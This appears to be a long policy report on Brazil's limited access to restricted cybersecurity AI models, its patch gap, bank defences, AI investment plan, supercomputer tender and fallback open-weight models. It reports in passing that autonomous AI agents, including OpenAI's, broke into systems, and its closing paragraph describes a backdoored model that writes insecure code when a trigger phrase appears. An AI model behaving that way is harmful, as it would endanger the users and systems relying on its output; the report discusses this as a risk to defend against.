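By August, Daybreak had two levels, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. Daybreak Blue gives most defenders a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer of its usual blocks. Daybreak Red gives closely supervised teams GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find flaws and test whether an attacker could use them. On a set of complex hacking tasks, Sol succeeded 1.5% of the time and Cyber 95%. Some of that gap probably comes from Sol refusing the tasks, since OpenAI also trained Cyber to refuse less often. The figures are therefore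 a poor measure of how much more skilled Cyber is.

In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, to be used over six months. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) described the initiative as global, with priority for defenders short of money, such as water and electricity utilities, local governments and community banks. Many Brazilian municipalities would fit that description, but two weeks later Brazilian officials still could not get access.

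OpenAI prefers verifying users to selecting them centrally, but verification still leaves a company deciding whom to trust. By the time Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) appeared in June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A large American bank can lobby a company in San Francisco more easily than a Brazilian state government can.

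### Danielle Ayres on defending against an unknown model

The clearest official Brazilian statement on Mythos came from Danielle Ayres, director of information security at GSI, the presidency's security office. Lacombe interviewed her for *Brasil não é Estado frágil diante de ameaças digitais* (2026) on 17 June at a security conference in Rio de Janeiro, while both Anthropic models were still offline.

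Ayres said that the Brazilian state was "not a fragile state, quite the contrary", and that its protective ecosystem was very good. She also said that Brazil could not defend itself against something it did not know, and that GSI had no deep knowledge of Mythos. GSI had studied other models and would rely on the standards it had. She was inclined to believe Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities and wanted the company to share the model with the world, so that everyone could understand the vulnerabilities and discuss its use.

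The two claims are compatible if the first concerns ordinary attacks and the second concerns Mythos. But the second weakens the first, because GSI has less reason to be confident that its systems would hold if it can't test them against the best available attacker. Ayres offered no test results or incident figures to show that Brazil is well protected, and a security director has a reason not to advertise weakness. França (2026) reported on 30 October, in *Agente de IA invade órgãos do governo brasileiro em novos ataques*, that criminals had used AI agents to break into Brazilian government bodies with almost no human involvement. This is evidence against Ayres's claim that Brazil is well protected, though governments with far larger security budgets also suffer break-ins.

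Her other claim is too strong if taken literally. Defenders rarely get to examine an attacker's tools, but they can install fixes, require a second proof of identity at login, separate important networks from ordinary ones and keep backups offline. These measures work against an intruder using Mythos as well as one using older methods. But without a comparable model, GSI can't search its own software as thoroughly as an intruder using Mythos could.

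Ayres also said that the world had changed about ten days earlier, when a company acting on a country's orders decided that Brazilians could not have a tool that the country's own government could use. This account combines two events. The US order of 12 June took Fable 5 away from Brazilians who had been using it. It did not affect the Brazilian government's access to Mythos, which Anthropic had been withholding by its own choice since April. This distinction affects what Brazil should ask for, because even if the US lifted every export control, GSI would still need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos.

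Ayres said GSI wanted to create a cybersecurity credit line for smaller companies at BNDES, the federal development bank. She gave the example of Embraer, which is well protected but buys from suppliers that may not be. The loans would pay for basic defences that don't require a restricted model.

### Brazil's requests to Anthropic and OpenAI

Three months later, Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) reported that Brazil had sought access without success. Two Brazilian government representatives said anonymously that they had tried to contact Anthropic and learned that admission depended on the laboratory's top management. Brazil's consulate in San Francisco, which specialises in technology diplomacy, also took up the matter but made no progress. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered the newspaper's questions.

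Officials from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Mexico also lacked access, according to agency heads and ministers at a conference in Cancún that Folha attended. Four of those countries had joined Pax Silica, a US-led technology supply initiative whose members were supposed to have priority, so Brazil's political distance from Washington can't fully explain why it lacked access.

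Folha wrote that only American and European authorities had access to the two programmes. This seems to conflict with the *Financial Times* list, which includes India, Japan and others. The reports may differ because a country can have a member company, as South Korea has with Samsung, while its government remains outside the programmes. ENISA was among the members named in June, but Correio do Povo's *UE obtém acesso ao Mythos* reported only in September that it had gained access, after months of negotiation. Folha reported that ENISA took more than two months to meet Anthropic's security standards.

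The anonymous officials' account fits either a decision to keep Latin America out or a slow process run by a few overworked people in California. Without a published list or a written refusal, outsiders can't tell which is right. Anthropic had written in June that it intended to expand much further geographically.

### Open applications since October

On 6 October, two weeks after Folha's article, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). The new Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and organisations apply through a website instead of waiting for an invitation. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

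| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to intrusions, analysing malicious software, checking for flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays |
| Specialized | Simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

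All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Former Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier, where Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant.

The rules exclude no country by name, and the Red Team tier has a separate list of requirements for government teams. A security team at GSI, Serpro or the Central Bank could therefore apply for Defense Access. It would have to verify its identity, describe its work, use two-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login rules become stricter and long-lived keys are no longer acceptable. These requirements are reasonable, and being unable to meet them would be a more urgent security problem than lacking Mythos.

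Folha's report is out of date on how to apply, but it may still be accurate about who has access, since no Brazilian government body is publicly known to have joined since the change. An application would settle the matter, because the government could publish the acceptance or refusal.

Joining the programme means giving up some sovereignty. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse. When a Brazilian agency uses Mythos to examine its software, that data could include descriptions of unrepaired flaws, held by an American company subject to the CLOUD Act. Some organisations are exempt from this data retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data in a cloud they control. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

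Brazil would go from having no access to having access that a foreign company can revoke. That is a clear improvement for this kind of work. If Anthropic withdrew Mythos a year later, the agency could not run new searches, but the flaws it had already repaired would stay repaired.

Brazilian organizations could also benefit from these models indirectly, through other companies' services. By August, sixteen large security and consulting firms, including IBM, Accenture and Palo Alto Networks, were offering OpenAI's models through their own services, and other firms can express interest on OpenAI's website. Anthropic likewise made Mythos 5's abilities available through security companies' products in August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Under Anthropic's current rules, an approved firm's staff can use Claude to examine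 a customer's systems and hand over a finished report, without letting the customer operate the model. A Brazilian bank could buy that service even if its government still had no access, but it would have to reveal its security weaknesses to one more foreign company.

### The patch gap

Brazil is not part of Glasswing but benefits from it, because Brazilian computers run the same Windows, Linux and Oracle software as computers elsewhere. When a member fixes a flaw in that software, the fix is available in Brazil too. Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, Reuters reported, and more than 33,000 of the flaws found through the project and Anthropic's own scans have so far been rated critical or high severity. OpenAI's work with open-source projects, which ITPro described in June, covers widely used software such as Python and the file-transfer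 tool cURL.

But a fix protects only the machines that have installed it. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a software fix and its installation on a given system. It is dangerous because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out the flaw from the lines that changed, and write an attack that works on any machine still running the old version. Rodolfo Avelino, a computer science professor at the São Paulo college Insper, told Folha that attackers can do this within days, and in many cases within hours.

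Suppose a company publishes a fix for its database software on day 0. Attackers reconstruct the flaw by day 2. A Brazilian agency tests the fix, waits for its monthly maintenance night and installs it on day 30. The patch gap is 30 days, and attackers have a working method against the agency for the last 28 of them. In general, the number of exposed days is the installation day minus the day the attack is ready, or zero if the agency installs the fix first. The numbers in this example and in the table are invented.

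| What the agency does | Attack ready | Agency protected | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates monthly, without access to the model | Day 2 | Day 30 | 28 |
| Gets access to the model but still updates monthly | Day 2 | Day 30 | 28 |
| Finds the flaw early with the model and switches off the affected function until the update | Day 2 | Day 0, provisionally | 0, if the measure works |
| Updates weekly, without access | Day 2 | Day 7 | 5 |
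| Updates within a day, without access | Day 2 | Day 1 | 0 |

In this example, weekly updating removes 23 of the 28 exposed days without any help from Anthropic. Early access removes none unless the agency acts on what it finds, for instance by taking a server off the internet before a fix exists. The advantage of daily updating depends on how fast the attackers are. If they needed six hours instead of two days, an agency that updated after 24 hours would still be exposed for 18 hours.

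Agencies have reasons for being slow to install fixes. A fix can break a working system, and a hospital can't restart its servers every time a supplier publishes one. The number of fixes is also growing. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many as usual, according to Anthropic, and Microsoft expected its own numbers to keep rising for some time.

The patch gap can widen even when an agency's staff work as hard as before. Suppose they can test and install 20 fixes a month, which is enough to keep up while suppliers publish 20. If suppliers start publishing 100, the backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 240 after three months. (These numbers are invented too.) The agency then has to choose which fixes to install first, and a wrong choice leaves a serious flaw open for months. The more flaws Glasswing's members repair, the worse this gets for organisations that update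 slowly. Anthropic recognised in June that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Fast updating works only when somebody else has published a fix. Serpro and Dataprev write much of the federal government's software themselves, and no foreign company is likely to search it for flaws on their behalf. If a benefits program written in Brasília has a hidden flaw, the state has to find it before an attacker does. Access to a strong model is most valuable for this kind of search. Patrick Rinski, who leads Palo Alto Networks' security consultancy in Latin America, told Folha that a job that used to take two years had been done better in four months. His company belongs to Glasswing and sells this kind of work, so the comparison is partly advertising, but engineers with access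 also told the newspaper that the models speed up the search as much as tenfold.

A Brazilian agency can start securing its software without waiting for Mythos. Anthropic's public models, which it can use without special permission, can review code, repair known problems and sort security alerts. They will miss flaws that Mythos would find, but they would probably still find many in a program that nobody has checked in ten years.

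### Wider access and the risk of spreading the capability

The argument for admitting few members is that each new one adds another way for the capability to leak. A dishonest employee could misuse the model, and a thief who took over a member's account could use it until someone noticed. The October break-ins count against Brazil because the agencies that most need help securing their networks are also the ones whose accounts would be easiest to steal. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from the models' own behaviour. A government could also use such a model against journalists or neighbouring countries, although that is as true of the governments already admitted as of Brazil's.

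Restricting a model mainly gives defenders time to prepare before its capabilities spread. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Members can use this time to search their own systems for flaws. An excluded country gets the fixes to shared software and faces fewer well-equipped attackers in the meantime, but it can't use the restricted model to check the software that only it runs, so it will be less prepared when the capability spreads.

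Restricting the models has also not kept the rest of the world safe from American AI. Folha cites an observatory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had counted 117 intrusions by autonomous AI systems, all of which began with American technology. In one of them, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Countries outside the programmes are exposed to such accidents but lack the developers' best tools to defend themselves.

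Members get only hosted access, which limits the risk of admitting more of them. Anthropic could monitor what a Brazilian team did and close its account. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so it does not see a small membership as the final arrangement.

On balance, the security argument supports strict conditions for each applicant much better than it supports excluding a whole region. A few Brazilian bodies with critical software and good controls, such as the Central Bank and Serpro, should qualify for the Defense tier on the published criteria. Caution is more justified in the top tier, where members simulate attacks on power grids and payment systems, which most Brazilian agencies have no need to do. Even with more capable models, defenders might not repair every flaw they found.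 CyberScoop cites research in which near-frontier models working without human guidance failed to repair a flaw completely or introduced new ones, so Brazil would need skilled staff to check the results.

### The Financial Stability Board and Brazil's banks

Banks were among the first to notice the divide between members and non-members. Within two weeks of the April announcement, TechCentral's *The AI model spooking the world's biggest banks* (2026) reported that a few American banks had Mythos while other institutions were looking for answers. Banks depend on one another's systems, so a flaw in an excluded bank's systems can also harm a member bank.

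Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said in April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies, including Brazil. Business Today, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to brief the board's members, at Bailey's request, on the weaknesses Mythos had found. *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* (McCann, 2026) reported in May that the company had agreed to do so.

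A briefing of this kind is useful to Brazil's Central Bank, but much less useful than access to the model. Supervisors can learn from it which types of old banking software are most at risk and which questions to ask the banks. To find out whether a particular program behind Pix has a flaw, somebody would have to run the model on that program.

The Central Bank's public response has focused on fraud and weak suppliers. Galípolo's August presentation to the banking industry listed dozens of recent measures. None are specific to frontier AI, but several would limit the damage from an AI-assisted attack. Payment institutions without Central Bank authorisation, and those that connect to the financial system's network through an outside technology provider, can send at most R$15,000 in a single transfer by Pix or TED, an older type of bank transfer. The providers now need at least R$15 million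 in capital and must meet stricter governance and risk rules. The Central Bank is also developing alerts for unusual movements in the system that settles Pix payments.

Rules like the transfer limit can work even against an attacker whose methods nobody understands. A thief who broke into one of these institutions would need at least 1,000 transfers to take R$15 million, which gives the alerts a chance to catch the theft before it is complete. Ordinary customers would hardly notice the limit, since the average Pix transaction in 2025 was about R$440 (R$35 trillion across 80 billion transactions). But the limit does not apply to large authorised banks with their own connections, and it does not prevent an attacker from stopping the system or reading its data.

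Brazilian banks have money to spend on the problem. Febraban (2026), the banking federation, expected their technology budgets to reach R$50.4 billion in 2026, after growing 58% in five years. That total covers everything from mobile apps to data centres, so it is weak evidence of how well the banks are defended. No Brazilian bank is publicly known to have joined Glasswing. The largest can probably buy similar help from the security firms that have access, but a small credit co-operative will depend on its software supplier to find flaws and its own staff to install the fixes.

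### Anthropic's pause in general releases

So far Brazil's exclusion has mainly concerned security work, but that may change. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Unlike the June order, the pause was Anthropic's own decision, and it affects ordinary American customers as much as Brazilian ones. Models already on sale remain available.

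The pause is only a modest sign that more of the best AI may stay private, because it comes from one company and has a stated condition for ending. OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model in August to build better safeguards, CyberScoop reported, and later released it. But if such pauses become longer or more common, the models that Brazilians can buy will fall further behind the ones that developers use themselves or give to selected partners.

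The existing access programmes would not solve that problem, because they are for security work. A Brazilian security team can apply to use Mythos, but a university laboratory in Campinas that wanted an unreleased model for chemistry, or a company that wanted one to design aircraft parts, would have no programme to apply to.

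## Building Brazilian capability

Foreign companies and governments can withdraw a model or refuse to supply it, so many people in Brazil want the country to have its own AI. That wish covers four aims, which differ enormously in cost.

The most expensive aim is a Brazilian frontier model. A company or laboratory would have to train it from scratch to compete with Claude, GPT and Gemini, then replace it within months as they improved. A specialised model only has to be good at one thing, such as Portuguese, Brazilian law or reading X-rays, and its developer can avoid most of the cost by starting from somebody else's model. Public computing capacity means machines that universities, ministries and start-ups can use to train or run models from any developer. The cheapest aim is to have enough people in Brazil with the skill to choose, adapt and test foreign models and find their faults.

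Brazil can make progress on one aim without advancing the others. It could acquire a supercomputer but have no model of its own, or train a model domestically that still runs on a foreign company's cloud. Of the possible precautions, the June 2026 suspension most strongly supports keeping a reserve model for an essential service, which requires computing capacity and skilled staff but not a Brazilian-made model.

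### The money in the Brazilian AI plan

The federal government's main programme for building AI capability is the PBIA, which it presented in July 2024 and revised in June 2025. The plan allots R$23.03 billion for 2024 to 2028. *Digital sovereignty and AI governance* (Santos Júnior, 2026), a preprint from the federal economic research institute Ipea, breaks down the total.

| Part of the plan | Actions | R$ billion | Share of total |
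|---|---|---|---|
| AI for business innovation | 9 | 13.79 | 60% |
| Infrastructure and AI development | 13 | 5.79 | 25% |
| AI in public services | 19 | 1.76 | 8% |
| Training and diffusion | 8 | 1.15 | 5% |
| Immediate measures, over twelve months | Counted separately | 0.44 | 2% |
| Regulation and governance | 5 | 0.10 | 0.45% |

The tiny share for regulation is weak evidence of neglect, since writing rules and paying inspectors costs far less than buying computers. Stronger evidence is that two bodies planned for this area, a national centre for algorithmic transparency and an ethics committee, did not yet exist in August 2026.

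The government's goals include a supercomputer among the world's five most powerful, a government cloud costing about R$1 billion, language models in Portuguese trained on national data, and 20,000 newly trained professionals a year until 2028. The government also wants to train 50 chip designers, which is too few to make Brazil independent in advanced chips. Under the government's timetable, a project led by the Instituto Eldorado in Campinas to design chips on the open RISC-V architecture should take 10 to 15 years, according to Vilela (2026), in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a report for the public news agency Agência Brasil.

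By December 2025, a little under a third of the way through the plan's period, 25 of its 54 actions had produced results, another 15 had started, and 14 had not started. The government had secured R$6.47 billion, or 28% of the planned total. Secured money has an identified source but may not have been paid out yet, so the government had spent at most that amount.

About R$4.5 billion of it came through Finep and R$1.2 billion through the development bank BNDES. Santos Júnior concludes that the plan runs mainly on subsidised credit, which economists at the University of Campinas consider a poor fit for frontier innovation. Their objection makes sense, because a company has to repay a loan even if the model it trained turns out to be useless, so it will prefer safe projects. But money from these agencies isn't always a loan. Finep's money for the supercomputer, for example, is a transfer to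 a research foundation.

The preprint also cites a 2024 study by Johansson Neto and colleagues, who sorted the plan's structural investment into Belli's eight layers of sovereignty. Close to half went to algorithms, about 20% each to data and computing, 11% to education, 2% to electricity and 1% to cybersecurity. Connectivity and regulation got no dedicated money. Santos Júnior reads this as favoring areas where Brazil already has scientists over the layers where it depends most on others. That criticism is fair for cybersecurity, but less so for electricity, the one layer on which Belli placed Brazil near the top.

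### Brazil's plan beside America's

The preprint mainly compares the PBIA with America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. Santos Júnior distinguishes three layers of sovereignty. Declared sovereignty is what a government claims in its plan. Instrumented sovereignty is what it funds, creates or imposes to back the claim. Exercised sovereignty is the control it ends up with. For example, a government declares sovereignty when it promises a national language model, instruments it when it funds the training, and exercises it when a ministry can use the model.

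Every part of the Brazilian plan presents sovereignty as a defence against dependence, and its instruments are mostly financial. The American plan takes autonomy for granted and aims for global technological dominance. It lists more than 90 federal actions (103 by a Stanford count), including deregulation, faster permits for data centres, export controls, and the sale abroad of chips, models and software as a package.

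Santos Júnior uses this contrast to argue that older classifications of what states do about AI are incomplete. They cover states that develop AI, regulate it or promote it at home, but not states that gain power by setting conditions on other countries' access. The June order against Anthropic's models was a clear example of that power. Brazil can't use the same power because it has no frontier model to withhold.

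The comparison describes how the Brazilian and American plans differ better than it explains why. The two countries differ in wealth, law and industry as well as in their position in AI production, and two cases can't show which of these differences produced the different plans. The preprint makes no causal claim about the plans' effects. A budget is also hard to compare with a list of regulatory changes. American companies pay for most American AI, so the US government can do a great deal by changing rules, whereas the Brazilian government has to find the money first.

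### The supercomputer tender

The PBIA's best-known purchase is an AI supercomputer. The national scientific computing laboratory (LNCC) in Petrópolis set up a committee in September 2025 to define its technical requirements (LNCC, 2025). By August 2026 the government was planning two machines, one American and one Chinese, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). Lula presented a wider package on 20 August, worth R$2.5 billion according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026).

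The Chinese part is a partnership between RNP, Brazil's national research network, and Huawei and iFlytek. It should start running in Rio de Janeiro in July 2027, at a public cost of R$1.276 billion over five years, and includes a national large language model. Having both American and Chinese machines spreads the risk, since neither government could cut off spare parts for both.

The open tender is for the other machine. FACC, a foundation that buys equipment for LNCC, estimated the machine's price at R$959 million. FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026) set out the tender's original terms in August. The machine would stand in a science park at Macaíba, near Natal in Rio Grande do Norte, and draw at most 3 megawatts. By comparison, the first phase of ByteDance's data centre at Pecém would have 200 megawatts of computing equipment.

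Officials announced a speed of 7,200 petaflops, but FACC set no minimum. Under its August terms, the bidder with the best result on each standard test would get full marks, and the others would get a proportionate share. A supplier could therefore win with a slower machine than the one Lula announced.

FACC was stricter about control. The table lists the August conditions that bear most on dependence; the weak points are inferences from the text.

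| Supplier's obligation | Danger it reduces | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Send no data outside without prior written permission | The supplier learning what users do | LNCC needs staff able to detect a breach |
| Make no remote update without permission | Remote interference or shutdown | LNCC has to check urgent security fixes quickly |
| Grant a perpetual, irrevocable licence for essential software | Loss of the right to run the machine | Free updates may end with the five-year warranty |
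| Let trained models run on other suppliers' machines, or face disqualification | Being tied to one manufacturer | Covers the models, not the machine |
| Train 40 engineers for at least 320 hours and provide 1,200 hours of expert mentoring a year | Permanent reliance on foreign engineers | Trained people can leave for better pay |

The scoring rewarded speed much more than the transfer of skills. Mentoring hours made up 5% of the technical mark, which made up 70% of the total. A supplier that offered twice as many hours as its rival would gain 1.75 points out of 100. FACC also promised extra points under criterion 8 to companies that shared the designs of older servers, but criterion 8 in the scoring table is delivery time.

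*Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that a later correction cut the weight of price from 30% of the total to 10% and gave national production 20%. To earn the points for national production, a company must show that it carries out certain manufacturing steps in Brazil. That may create jobs and some industrial experience, but a server assembled in Brazil around a foreign AI chip still depends on the foreign chipmaker.

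The tender also bans consortia, so one company has to supply the chips, storage, network, software, installation and training. This gives LNCC a single company to hold responsible, but the ban is hard to reconcile with the ambition The Brazilian Report described of building a machine that does not depend on any single supplier.

Before the machine is ready, the supplier must provide at least 5% of the promised capacity, and the correction allows it to do so from a cloud or its own premises. Queiroz (2026) points out in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* that the documents do not clearly require those to be in Brazil. The first users of a machine meant to reduce foreign dependence might therefore send their data abroad.

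FACC postponed the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November, then on 29 October cancelled the session to consolidate the specifications. It had set no new date by early November. Bidders will get another 35 working days after it republishes the rules, so the supplier will almost certainly be chosen in 2027. Delivery can take up to 520 days, so the machine may arrive in 2028 or even 2029. The payments also depend on Finep releasing the money.

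### How long a frontier training run would take

The length of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it requires divided by the speed the machine achieves in practice. A useful yardstick is 10^26 operations, above which California's 2025 law on AI developers counts a model as a frontier model. A developer with better methods can reach the same quality with fewer operations, so this number is not a minimum for a good model.

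Brazil's best-known public supercomputer is LNCC's Santos Dumont. Eviden, the French supplier of its latest upgrade, gives its speed as 18.85 petaflops, according to BeBeez's *Brazil’s National Scientific Computing lab completes upgrade of Santos Dumont supercomputer* (2025). One petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, so the sum is:

10^26 ÷ (18.85 × 10^15) ≈ 5.3 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 168 years

Other sources give different speeds for the same computer. LNCC's *Carta de Serviço ao Cidadão* gives 20 petaflops and Vilela gives 27. TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists the newest part of the machine at 14.29 petaflops on a standard test and 20.26 in theory. Eviden's figure seems to combine the old and new parts. DCD's *Brazil's National Scientific Computing Lab begins upgrade of Santos Dumont supercomputer* reported that the upgrade would add 17 petaflops to the 1.85 provided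 by a 2019 expansion, for a total of 18.85. Chips of such different ages would be hard to use together in a single training run.

Numerical precision makes a bigger difference. Scientists who simulate the weather or an oil field usually store each number in 64 bits, because small rounding errors can build up. Neural networks work with less precise numbers, so AI developers train with 16 or even 8 bits, and a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. The Next Platform's *Brazil Lays The Hardware Foundation For Its AI Ambitions* converts 400 petaflops at 64 bits into about 3,200 at 8 bits, a factor of eight. Applying that factor reduces the 168 years to 21. The real figure could be lower, because Santos Dumont's Nvidia GH200 chips have circuits designed for low-precision work.

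The figure goes back up in practice because chips in a large machine spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Engineers measure utilisation as the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful training. FACC requires the supplier to demonstrate that share, but on a fairly small model, Llama 3.1-8B, and sets no minimum. The table assumes 40%, a plausible value for a well-run large job.

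| Machine and assumption | Petaflops | 10^26 operations at full use | At 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos Dumont, TOP500 test at 64 bits | 14.29 | 222 years | 554 years |
| Santos Dumont, Eviden's figure | 18.85 | 168 years | 420 years |
| Santos Dumont, Eviden's figure converted to 8 bits | 151 | 21 years | 53 years |
| Planned machine, if 7,200 is its speed in training | 7,200 | 161 days | 402 days |
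| Planned machine, if 7,200 counts 4-bit operations and training uses 8 bits | 3,600 | 322 days | 2.2 years |

Vilela does not give the precision behind the 7,200 petaflops, but it is very unlikely to be 64 bits. TOP500 lists Harpia, a computer that the oil company Petrobras installed in 2025, at 75.2 petaflops on the 64-bit test, drawing 2 megawatts. At the same efficiency, 3 megawatts would give about 112 petaflops. Newer chips are more efficient, but nowhere near the 64 times needed to reach 7,200.

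The usual comparison with Santos Dumont therefore exaggerates the speedup. Dividing 7,200 by Vilela's 27 gives a speedup of 267 times. If the 7,200 is for 8-bit arithmetic and the 27 is for 64-bit, the rule of eight reduces this to about 33 times, which is still a very large improvement.

Officials have called Santos Dumont the country's most powerful computer, but Harpia's test result is about five times as high. Science minister Luciana Santos also said that the new machine would be among the world's ten most powerful. That is very unlikely on the standard list, where Harpia ranked only 37th in June 2026, though it might be true among public machines ranked by low-precision AI work.

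Even on the favourable assumption, one training run of 10^26 operations would occupy the whole machine for more than 13 months, while universities, companies and ministries waited. Developers also make many trial runs before the final one. By the time the model was finished, the leading models elsewhere would have improved.

The machine looks much better suited to smaller models. FACC uses the common estimate that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would therefore need 6.3 × 10^24 operations. At 40% use, the planned machine could do that in 25 days, compared with more than three years on Santos Dumont at 8 bits. This is a strong argument for buying the machine, but only as a tool for specialised models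 and research.

### Sabiá-4, SoberanIA and Manacá-1B

The company Maritaca AI makes the most developed Brazilian models. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes how its researchers built the latest generation with colleagues from Jusbrasil, a legal information company. They trained the model further to predict the next word in Portuguese text and Brazilian legal documents. They extended the amount of text it can process at once to 128,000 tokens, enough for a court file of a few hundred pages. Then they trained it on examples of good answers in conversation, programming and legal work, and finally on data about which answers were preferred.

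Laitz and colleagues tested Sabiá-4 on conversation in Brazilian Portuguese, knowledge of Brazilian law, long documents, following instructions, standardised exams, and tasks involving tools or web browsing. It handled legal drafting, long conversations and multi-step tasks better than Maritaca's earlier models. The researchers report that it offers a favourable balance of cost and performance compared with other companies' models.

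That last result is about value for money. A foreign model could still score higher at a higher price, and a court might pay it for a difficult case. The comparison also dates from February 2026, and the leading American developers have released stronger models since, so it can't show how Sabiá-4 compares with the best foreign models in December. A court could find out by giving Sabiá-4 and a leading foreign model the same hundred old cases and having its own clerks mark the answers.

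Maritaca began with "continued pre-training", which means further training of an existing model. *Introducing Bode* (2024) reports that the first Sabiá models, from 2023, were built this way from GPT-J and Meta's LLaMA, both foreign. The original developers can't withdraw those copies, but a new model inherits the old one's faults. Maritaca will also need another good base model for each new generation, unless it can afford to train one itself.

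Maritaca sells access to its models, so its customers still depend on a company that can end the service. That company is at least subject to Brazilian law and courts. But if it rented its servers from an American cloud provider, a US government order could still affect the service.

SoberanIA, a project of the state government of Piauí, is named for its political aim, sovereignty. It is meant to provide a Portuguese-language model for public services. No publicly known test compares it with the foreign models of late 2026, so there is little basis for judging its quality. Before relying on it, a ministry should ask for such a test, the name of any model it is built on, and the location of the machines that run it.

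*Manacá-1B (2026)*, a paper from August, presents a much smaller, open model that other researchers can reproduce. By a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with a billion parameters (the "1B" in the name) needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, which Santos Dumont could do in under two hours at the speed Eviden reports. This kind of model won't replace Claude in a ministry, but it lets Brazilian researchers trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, which they can't do with most foreign models. Working on it also trains people who could later audit larger models. Its creators depended on Claude in a harmless way, using it to check the clarity and references of their manuscript.

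### Open-weight models as a way out

For most organisations, the quickest protection against losing a hosted model is to download a foreign open-weight one. They give up little quality by doing so, because these models are now only slightly behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores on 3 December that the best of them, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

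An office that was satisfied with the best closed model in September would therefore lose little by using Kimi in December. The estimates are less informative about specifically Brazilian work, such as applying social security rules, because international benchmarks rarely test it. They also exclude models that developers keep private or share only with selected partners, so a security team that wants the abilities of Mythos can't assume that an open-weight model will provide them three months later.

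A gap of three months is still far shorter than the wait for the Macaíba machine. An agency that sorts benefit claims could prepare a reserve model now, on servers it already has or can buy:

1. Download the weights in a file format that can't carry hidden programs, and check that nobody has altered the files.
2. Run the model on servers without an internet connection.
3. Give it a thousand old claims with known outcomes and count the mistakes, separately for different groups of claimants.
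4. If it makes too many, train it further on other old claims, then test it on cases it has not seen.
5. Have the staff use it for a day every few months, so that they know it works when they need it.

The hardest part is finding skilled staff. Most federal bodies report trouble hiring or keeping them, and few could do all this alone. A shared team at Serpro or Dataprev could do the first two steps once for many agencies, but each agency would have to help with testing because it knows its own cases best.

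Running such a service on LNCC's new machine would be risky. FACC asks for 97% availability. If that is a share of total time, the machine could be down for about 11 days a year without breaking the contract, which is tolerable for research but not for a hospital.

The main objection to the best open-weight models is that they are Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of these models a security risk. They warned that removing the models later would take years and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs also want to build up American open models, so their aims are industrial as well as security-related.

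Running the model locally deals with only some of the dangers covered by the objection. A model on a disconnected server can't send Brazilians' data to China. However, its developer could have trained it to behave badly, such as by writing insecure code, when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and ordinary tests would probably never include that phrase. A model can also make serious mistakes or give slanted answers on Chinese politics without anyone having planned it. Further training may reduce the slant, but it can't guarantee that a hidden behaviour is gone.

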